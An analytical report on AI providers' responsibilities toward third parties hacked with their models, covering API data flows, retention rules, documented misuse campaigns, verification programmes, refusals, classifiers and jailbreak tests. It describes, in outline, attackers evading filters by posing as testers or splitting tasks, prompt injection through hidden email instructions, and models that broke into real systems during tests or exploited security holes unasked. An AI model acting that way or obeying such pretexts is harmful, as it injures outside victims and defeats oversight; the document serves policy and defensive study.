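# What AI model providers owe to the third parties their models are used to attack

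## Who provides the model, and how does it reach other people's systems?

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data and has many uses, including writing and running code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies develop the most capable ones and sell access to them. Customers connect these models to tools such as a web browser or a command line to make agents, which can take a long series of actions on the internet toward a goal. Most customers use agents for ordinary work, but some use them to break into computers belonging to people who have never dealt with the AI company.

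Those people are third parties. They have no contract with the company or the attacker, and they had no say in which safeguards the company chose. What the company owes them is unsettled in both law and ethics. Much of the answer depends on what the company could have seen and stopped, which in turn depends on the route a request takes.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a small firm sells a service, built on Anthropic's model Claude, that checks websites for security holes. A user types in a web address and asks for a check. This is a routine test if the user owns the site, but it is the start of a break-in if somebody else owns it and has not agreed to the check.

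The firm's software sends the user's words to the model through an API, an interface that carries requests from a customer's program to a model running on someone else's computers. It also sends a list of available tools, describing what each does and what inputs it takes. One tool might fetch a page from a given address. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps that follow. The model replies with a structured request containing a tool's name and inputs. The firm's code runs the tool and sends the result back in a new request, together with the earlier messages. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of requesting another tool.

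Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* likewise leaves developers to execute the calls. The traffic that reaches the stranger's server therefore normally comes from machines the firm owns or rents. However, Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and some code execution on its own servers, and OpenAI offers containers in which it runs commands for the customer. Even so, Anthropic says most tool traffic goes to tools that customers define and run themselves.

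The provider is the company that develops the model and makes it available. The attack does not come from its computers, but every round of the loop passes through them with the earlier rounds attached, including the address, the command, and whatever the server sent back. A provider that examined this traffic could follow much of an intrusion step by step, and could end the model's part in it by blocking the answers or closing the account. It could not see the code behind the tools, or anything the firm did without the model. It also could not tell whether the site's owner had consented, which separates a security test from a crime, since a user can simply claim to have consent.

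The firm in the example is the deployer, the business that builds the model into a product. If it rents the model through a cloud company, that company is a further link. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party in such a chain typically sees and controls only the part it manages, and that nobody sees the whole. For the website checker the division looks roughly like this:

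| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Anthropic | On direct access: prompts, the model's tool requests and the results sent back | An answer, an account, or access to the model |
| Cloud host | Amazon, if the firm rents Claude there | The same exchanges, so far as it examines or keeps them | A customer's access to the model or the whole service |
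| Deployer | The firm selling the checks | Its own code, its users' accounts and every tool call | Any tool call before it runs, and any user |
| User | The person who typed the address | Their own purpose, and what the product displays | The task |
| Target | The owner of the website | Traffic arriving at the server | That traffic, by blocking it or repairing the hole |

The target knows the least about who is behind an attack. It receives requests from an internet address, and these need not identify the model, the firm or the user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that some online services can trace an action only to a pseudonymous user. It proposes "identity binding", which would link an agent to a person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. When an OpenAI model escaped from a test in 2026 and got into another company's systems,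 that company thought the intruder was a human group and called the FBI, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals Claude AI model hacked three companies during tests*. A victim in this position does not know which provider to ask for help, even if the provider could cut off the model at once.

### Where the provider loses sight

So far the firm has bought access from Anthropic directly. It might instead use Amazon Bedrock, through which Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from many companies. The provider delivers its software, and AWS copies it into accounts that the provider cannot enter, so the provider cannot see the logs there, customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS monitors use instead, and may run automated checks for breaches of its own rules or the provider's, as its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains. It may also ask customers for an explanation, and suspend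 customers that break the rules or do not reply.

Anthropic still sets terms for using its models on AWS. AWS's *Data retention* lists three models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, that customers can use by default only if they let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let its staff review them. Anthropic requires this, but the records stay with AWS. In June 2026 AWS still had a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allowed it to share such data with the provider. By November it called the setting "legacy" and shared none of the data. A provider that can set conditions for its host can hardly claim to be powerless, but it would probably have to learn of an attack from AWS, the customer or the victim.

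Two firms that both use Claude on Amazon may be visible to different companies, because who holds the records depends on the product. Amazon holds the data from Bedrock, while Anthropic holds the data from a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

Records matter because some attacks do not show in any single request. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. It adds that its detection software can find espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. OpenAI makes much the same point in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). But both companies also sell to businesses, such as banks and hospitals, that do not want an AI company to hold their data. Under zero data retention, which is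 meant for such customers, the provider keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. When it approves a customer for zero retention, it excludes that customer from those logs, and the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its own users follow OpenAI's policies.

The two companies have tried to resolve this dilemma in different ways, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its strongest models on every platform. In August, OpenAI previewed a system in which software examines stored content that OpenAI's staff cannot read. The company receives only the category and severity of an alert, and can then decide whether to act against the account. In September, Anthropic followed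 with a design, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage and sends alerts directly to the customer, whose staff handle them.

Alerting the customer helps the owner of a server under attack when a thief has stolen that customer's credentials, which Anthropic reports has happened, but not when the customer is the attacker. The banks and other large companies for which Anthropic built the system are unlikely attackers, so this gap may be small in practice. Anthropic worked out the design with more than 100 customers. Many of them are probably targets too, but Anthropic consulted them as customers.

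Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time filters still apply to these customers, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, and the company may withdraw the exemption. The retention rule does not apply to earlier Claude models. On Bedrock, for instance, AWS keeps no record of what customers do with Claude Opus 4.8.

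Once a provider publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download, run and alter the model without the provider's involvement. Customers can reach a hosted model only through an API or an app. The website-checking firm could run an open-weight model entirely on its own machines, leaving the developer no log to inspect and no account to close. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, that people with a little technical skill can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot correct flaws in copies that people have already downloaded, so it has to take any precautions before release. AWS keeps suspicious traffic to OpenAI's hosted models but exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, perhaps because an attacker could download those anyway.

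Ramakrishnan acknowledges that open release has benefits: outside researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, and wide availability may reduce the power of a few large companies. As a middle course, a developer can give different users different levels of access. Operators of critical infrastructure, for example, might get a new model early so that they can find and patch their own weaknesses before the public has it. A provider controls a hosted model only while the weights stay secret. If thieves copy them, the provider has no more control over the copies than if it had published the weights.

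### Four ways a stranger gets hurt

In a directed attack, a customer or user deliberately uses the model to break into someone else's system. Hackers have done this with Claude, as Anthropic disclosed and Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* reported.

In a hijacking, an outsider takes over an innocent customer's agent. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions. The user's email agent reads the instructions, collects sensitive messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. Security specialists call this kind of attack prompt injection.

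An agent can also exceed its instructions when nobody intends harm. Ramakrishnan mentions an OpenAI agent that spent $31 of its user's money on eggs without being told to buy them. The harm to a third party could be worse. According to a summary in Contra's *Protect Your Website*, the firm Truffle Security gave agents simple research tasks on copies of corporate websites. When the legitimate route to the information was broken, agents found and exploited a security hole to complete the task.

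Lastly, a provider's own tests can reach other people's systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had broken into real organisations' systems, which they had treated as part of the exercise (quoted in Willison, 2026). In this case the provider is also the deployer and the user, with no customer between it and the target.

What follows is mainly about directed attacks. Holding a provider responsible for them is hard because a criminal's free choice comes between the provider's conduct and the harm. In the industry's own account of shared responsibility, the Frontier Model Forum divides the work of securing agents among developers, deployers, toolmakers, users and others, but excludes malicious actors who use agents to mount attacks. The Forum lists "third party entities" among the responsible parties, but it means the merchants and websites that agents deal with,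 which it treats as helpers in spotting agents that overstep their authority.

### Duties, promises and obligations

A provider may "owe" something to a target because the law requires it, because the provider has promised it, or because it would be wrong not to do it. A footnote in OpenAI's announcement on zero retention shows the difference between law and promise. The law obliges OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for review even when a customer has zero retention, and the customer cannot bargain this duty away. Monitoring for other misuse is closer to a voluntary commitment, since OpenAI presents it as a system of its own design, which it is reworking to suit its customers. Such a commitment may become binding if a company writes it into a contract, but ordinarily only the parties to the contract can enforce it, and the target is not one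 of them. A moral obligation depends on neither law nor contract. One might think, for instance, that a provider that notices a break-in should warn the victim even if no law requires it.

If no statute gives the target a claim, it would have to rely mainly on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Negligence is liability for harm caused by breaching a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause certain kinds of harm to certain people. To prove negligence, the owner of the website would have to show that Anthropic owed a duty to people in the owner's position, that it breached that duty, perhaps by ignoring obvious signs of a break-in, and that the breach caused the loss. Under strict liability, the provider would have to pay for harm it caused however careful it had been.

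Ramakrishnan concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Some stricter rules would apply if software counted as a product, but that question is still open. Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing economic loss only in narrow circumstances, which particularly affects victims of hacking because much of the harm they suffer is economic.

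## How have hosted models been used in attacks?

In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the operation may have affected 17 or more organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

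The criminal kept a file of standing instructions for Claude Code that falsely described the work as network testing under official contracts. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, extracted passwords, helped the criminal get deeper into victims' networks and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then read stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim, and wrote tailored ransom notes. The demands started at $75,000 in Bitcoin and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

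Anthropic banned the accounts, began work on software to recognise this kind of activity, and shared technical details with partners. It did not say how it had found the operation or whether it had warned the victims.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

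People chose the targets, and the group's own software split each attack into small technical jobs. It passed these to several copies of Claude, which looked for weak points, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved break-ins, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human part took two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though people made the most important decisions.

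The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and each job looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign ran several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it identified them. It also alerted the authorities, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and improved its detection software. It did not publish how soon it told each victim, which would matter to an organisation that was still losing data.

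Both attackers posed as security testers, and a provider cannot check that claim from its traffic. But in the extortion case Claude was writing ransom notes, which no genuine test would involve.

### The 832 banned accounts

We can learn little about ordinary misuse from two dramatic cases. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to study, so the 832 are neither all the banned accounts nor a random sample of them. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

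Most of these 832 people used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 67% wanted help with malware, and 65% wanted help disguising files or code. Only 54 people, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also point to a change in what users asked for. Requests for help with what attackers do after getting in rose, by 8.9% for those connected with finding accounts on a network and 6.2% for automated data theft, while requests for building tools fell by 12%.

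The rise is limited evidence of a shift. The researchers designed the score to measure how worrying the misuse was, not whether an attack would succeed, so an account can score highly without a known victim. Hardly any accounts seem to have scored above medium, either. Anthropic supplied eleven months of the data, covering 793 accounts, for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual survey by the American telecoms company Verizon. Verizon reports that Anthropic rated less than 1% of them high or critical. Verizon describes the inputs to the rating somewhat differently, so the comparison is rough, but the main movement was probably from low to medium.

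### Attacks in 2026

The cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, run from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic selected them as the most notable and novel it had found, and says that they "aren't typical misuse". The main attacks on computer systems were these:

| Attackers | Targets | What they obtained | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|---|
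| Operators whose methods fit Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Mailboxes, drone software, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Running phishing, carrying out parts of break-ins, and rebuilding malware that security products had detected |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Software suppliers and their customers, an airline, an energy company | Over a terabyte from one company, and data on about 200 customers of another | Finding leaked passwords, exploring networks, extracting data |
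| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Student data, citizens' records, and access to a retailer's live systems | Searching security products for unknown flaws, day and night |
| A Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | 26 gigabytes from one victim, and an AI vendor's access keys | Probing many targets at once |
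| A French-speaking hacktivist working alone | 42 political parties, media outlets and related bodies | Access to at least 14 of them, and about 140,000 records that included political opinions | Writing attack tools, and building a site to look people up by name |

Most of the detail comes from Anthropic alone, but some of it has outside support. Microsoft had already published a report in July on the method the espionage group used to reach guests through hotel Wi-Fi.

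Several of these attackers used other people's accounts. The hacktivist worked for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the provider. A ShinyHunters affiliate took a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. The keys' legitimate owners paid for the computing, and the attacks appeared under their names. Even careful identity checks by the provider would have found nothing wrong with these customers.

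The degree of human control also varied between attacks. In one ShinyHunters operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. But Anthropic also says that a person directed every step in several of the most serious cases.

The main account of one large breach comes from an outside investigator, the Israeli company Gambit Security, which found that an attacker had broken into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude Code carried out about 75% of the remote commands, according to SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies*, and the attacker had at first posed as part of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. According to a news story quoted by the security expert Schneier in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude initially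 warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. This suggests that the company did not act until an outsider had found the attack, although its own traffic had contained thousands of the commands.

SC Media describes a single hacker in this case, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Gambit found that the attacker had also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico*, OpenAI said that its tools had refused requests that broke its rules. Both could be true if some requests looked harmless. Mexico's national digital agency had not commented on the breach when Engadget published its article. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo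 Alto Networks, traced what appears to be related activity to June 2026, so the bans may not have stopped the people responsible.

OpenAI's own disclosures describe more modest help. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who wanted to improve software for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes accounts that apparently served Chinese intelligence and had targets in Taiwan's semiconductor industry. OpenAI banned both sets of accounts. In October 2025, before most of the attacks in the table, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not getting new offensive abilities from its models. Verizon, citing Google's threat-intelligence researchers among others, says that reports of hacking tools with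 AI-written code or built-in language models increased in late 2025 and early 2026.

### How much did the models add?

Nobody has compared these attackers with similar ones who had no AI, so the evidence on how much the models helped is indirect. Anthropic looks at the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. It reports break-ins that took two or three hours and individuals who handled dozens of victims at once, and it concludes that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Its investigators can read what the attackers typed, so they are well placed to judge. But they give no measured baseline, and Anthropic sells the models whose capabilities they are describing.

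The 832 accounts offer some support for the idea that AI makes up for a lack of skill. When Guru and colleagues took technical skill out of the risk score, skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score, so less skilled users were often doing things nearly as worrying as experts were. The evidence would be stronger if the score recorded successful attacks.

Verizon is more sceptical. It counted the existing hacking tools that could perform each technique attackers had asked Claude to help with. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. Phishing made up 44% of the methods attackers worked on with Claude for getting into a network, but its share of actual breaches stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing of organisations more successful. This is only weak evidence that AI made no difference,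 because the share could also have stayed level while phishing and other attacks all became more common.

The share of breaches in Verizon's data that began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. Attackers were also using Claude to exploit such flaws, but Verizon does not show that AI caused the increase. Its breach data end in November 2025, before the Mexican case was discovered and today's strongest models were released. Verizon warned that its assessment might be obsolete by publication.

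Counting techniques also misses newly discovered flaws, because exploiting one in a familiar type of software counts as a familiar technique even if no existing tool can do it. The Chinese-speaking group found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a single month, and the hacktivist used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, the website software, against at least four sites. Anthropic can therefore correctly say that none of the 2026 operations depended on an entirely new technique, even though some victims faced a flaw that nobody had told them to fix.

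The models also made mistakes that slowed attackers down. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude reported finding passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The attackers apparently failed to break into most of the roughly 30 targets. Claude has improved since then, and models worked unsupervised for longer in the 2026 cases, so the 2025 mistakes are a poor guide to how reliable current models are.

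The providers' figures include only attackers who were caught. Careful attackers who spread their work over several accounts, or used a cloud service whose records the provider could not see, are less likely to appear. The published case studies, meanwhile, overrepresent the most striking operations. These two biases cannot be reliably combined into an estimate of how common such attacks are. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models in the period its September report covers, but this finding is hard to interpret because undetected misuse would produce the same figures. The company points to the extra safeguards on those models, which may well have worked.

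The effect of AI on an attack is also different from the effect of one company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages. The hacktivist compared findings from several models, and anyone can download software that organises AI agents for an attack. If Anthropic had refused to help, some of these people would probably have used other models and lost some speed or quality. None of these studies measured how much they would have lost, which depends on how good the alternatives were at the time.

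There is strong evidence that models save attackers time and labour, but much weaker evidence that they enable attacks that would otherwise be impossible. These savings can still create new victims. Anthropic argues that lower costs make it worthwhile for criminals to attack targets they would previously have ignored. Those targets are likely to include small organisations with little money for security.

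## What can a provider do to prevent attacks, and does it work?

A provider of a hosted model can act before an attacker gets access, while the attacker is using the model, and after a break-in has begun. Anthropic and OpenAI do all three. Outside researchers have tested refusals and filters hard, but there is much less evidence on whether closing accounts keeps attackers away or how often victims get a warning.

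### Checking who the customer is

Providers may know little about their ordinary customers. On June 12, 2026, a US government order required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off access to both models for all users.

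Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate their checks on people who want the abilities most useful for hacking. Under trusted access, the provider relaxes some restrictions for customers who prove who they are and explain what they do. In April 2026 OpenAI announced plans to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

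Anthropic expanded its own scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, in October. It has three tiers: Defense Access, which is the only one open to individuals, and Red Team Access and Specialized Access, which are for organisations. Applicants describe their organisation and security work, prove their identity and vouch for their own security controls. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days, and it reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton recounts getting permission for dual-use security work a few days after applying.

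Verifying a customer's identity does not show what they will do next, and a thief can use an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic has therefore told Defense Access customers to adopt phishing-resistant login checks and stop using API keys by December 15, 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. A seven-day limit would probably have given less time to the ShinyHunters affiliate who used a victim's key for about three weeks. But these rules cover only Defense Access customers, and attackers can steal other customers' keys too.

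The programme also shuts out some honest businesses. Anthropic does not yet accept applications from firms that want to build the less restricted model into a product for their own customers, such as a security scanner. The website-checking firm described earlier would have to use the ordinary model, or get approval for its own staff to run the checks and hand over a report. This restriction protects website owners, because Anthropic can vet the firm but not everyone who types in an address. Anthropic may also turn away organisations that it cannot verify or that someone could force to share their access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

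Members must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for misuse. But organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can join with zero data retention. Anthropic would be less likely to notice a rogue employee at one of these organisations, even though the organisations have some of the most capable versions of its models.

### Releasing the strongest abilities in stages

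A provider can give a few defenders access to a new model before anyone else, so that they can use its hacking abilities to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners a preview of a model that the company did not plan to make generally available. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested this model on a simulated attack on a company network. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

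In June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work.

OpenAI similarly limited access to its model Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). It gave the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident that the model would help defenders without helping attackers too much. It did not name the organisations in the group.

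Giving a chosen group of defenders a head start delays the provider's sales and other defenders' access. A small software company whose product runs in thousands of offices may need the head start as much as a power company does. The head start may also be short, since the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by only four to seven months.

The abilities these restrictions cover are growing quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built. The main outside tests of safeguards described below predate these models.

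### Training the model to refuse

Nearly all developers train their models to refuse certain requests. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, including refusals. This requires no separate system, but the results are unpredictable. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that a model may respond differently to the same prompt each time, and that users can reword a request until it works. Prompting that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

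Refusal rates have improved. Forlini reports that Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate requests in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who is refused can reword the request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give roughly even odds of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated refusals may draw attention to the account, but the single-request rate still overstates the protection against a persistent attacker.

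OpenAI acknowledged that Astra might also refuse legitimate work. A request to find and patch a flaw resembles a request to find and exploit one.

### Screening requests and answers

Classifiers add a check that does not depend on the model refusing. They are smaller AI systems that examine what a user asks for and what the model produces, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI both use them. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user is told, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

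Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it also moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards.

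The government's order in June followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. Because Anthropic built the classifier with this technique in mind, that figure doesn't measure how well it blocks others. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

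It is unclear how many victims the change protected. Every model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, though Anthropic did not say by how much. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of jailbreaks. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, and the Amazon finding might well have scored zero too.

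Classifiers face a harder problem with security testing. Suppose a bank hires testers to break into its own network. They obtain an employee's password, use it to gain an administrator's powers and move on to the payments server. A thief would need help with the same steps and could show the model a forged contract. Anthropic accepts that only the context separates the two: who is doing the work, and with whose authorisation. It sorts requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

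| Kind of use | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
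| Benign | Secure coding, patching, analysing logs, responding to a break-in | Allow |

The attackers in both 2025 campaigns posed as security testers. That should not help under this scheme, because Fable 5 is supposed to block penetration testing no matter who asks for it. Genuine testers have to apply for verification. In July 2026, Anthropic let verified users of its Opus and Sonnet models unlock high-risk dual uses, but the ordinary application did not unlock prohibited uses.

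Safeguards also hinder people outside security. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The two sets of tasks were different, so the weaker model may not explain the whole gap. Diversions lowered Fable 5's overall result by less than one percentage point.

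### How hard are the safeguards to get past?

The broadest public comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards. The researchers combined 67 publicly known or easily devised building blocks for jailbreaks in 1,000 random ways, and an experienced tester chose 500 further combinations. They tested models by using these combinations with 360 harmful requests, divided equally among cyberattacks and chemical, biological, explosive, and radiological or nuclear weapons. To save money, they first tried each combination on a few requests and continued only with those that worked on at least half of them.

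They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one of the five areas. In July 2026 they reported these results for the four companies' newest models:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
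| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

These totals cover all five areas, so they don't measure cyber safeguards alone. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. But the differences between companies are far too large for these details to explain. Timm and colleagues checked their automated scoring against human judgements of 600 responses. The scoring counted only 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the true counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher.

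Scoring deserves this scrutiny because it can be badly wrong. In an experiment by Riegler and colleagues, an AI judge scored 40% of 225 attacks on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, as successful. One of the researchers read those responses and found no usable harmful content in any of them. The judge had often scored neatly structured refusals as help. The same check on GPT-4o found usable harmful content in 45.8% of attacks.

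Timm and colleagues also propose a minimal standard. A model should have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass harm. To meet it, they recommend layering several defences: monitoring the model's reasoning before it answers, monitoring signals inside the model, filtering requests and answers separately, training the model to put its developer's rules above a user's instructions, and testing combinations of jailbreaks. Developers have publicly described these defences, and more than one company already uses them. A judge could consider that when deciding whether leaving one out was negligent.

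The standard is deliberately low. It leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which work better against well-protected models but take more resources. FAR.AI's tests also covered only chat exchanges, not agents with tools, although the most serious attacks on record used agents.

AISI's work shows how much the missing kinds of attack can matter. The technology news site The Decoder reported that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 in late June and found no universal jailbreaks.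 OpenAI's changes may explain the difference, or AISI's experts may have used stronger methods. Passing the minimal standard therefore doesn't prove that a model would resist a skilled team for a day.

Safeguards have nevertheless improved. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of request, though they found weaknesses in every system they tested. Protection was also uneven. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of testers, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that biological misuse took five hours to unlock and other harmful content ten minutes. Models' capability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance, and Davies credits engineering investment for the differences. By the time of FAR.AI's tests,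 Anthropic had been improving its classifiers for more than a year, and OpenAI had been improving its layered defences for nearly as long.

### Watching the whole account

An attacker can get past a filter that judges one request at a time by splitting the attack into smaller requests. They might ask a model which computers on a network are responding, then ask for help with a faulty login script, and later ask it to sort documents by subject. An IT department could make all three requests as part of its routine work. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign divided up its work this way.

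Providers can design filters to take account of earlier messages in a conversation, as Timm and colleagues recommend, but this does not help when the pieces are in different conversations. Providers then have to compare requests across an account, and sometimes across several. Since nobody is waiting for an answer, they can use slower and more thorough software than they use for live screening. In May 2025, Anthropic was already running more powerful classifiers after the fact to find jailbreak attempts that its live filters might have missed. People then investigate suspicious accounts.

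Zero retention limits this kind of monitoring, which works best against careless or hurried attackers. Rescorla discusses a related case, in which Chinese AI companies secretly used Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic reported that the companies hid the source of their requests and mixed in innocent ones. One company made over 3 million exchanges in total, far fewer than the more than 2 billion requests that OpenAI was reportedly handling each day in 2025. A hacker who needs only a few thousand answers is even harder to find by volume alone.

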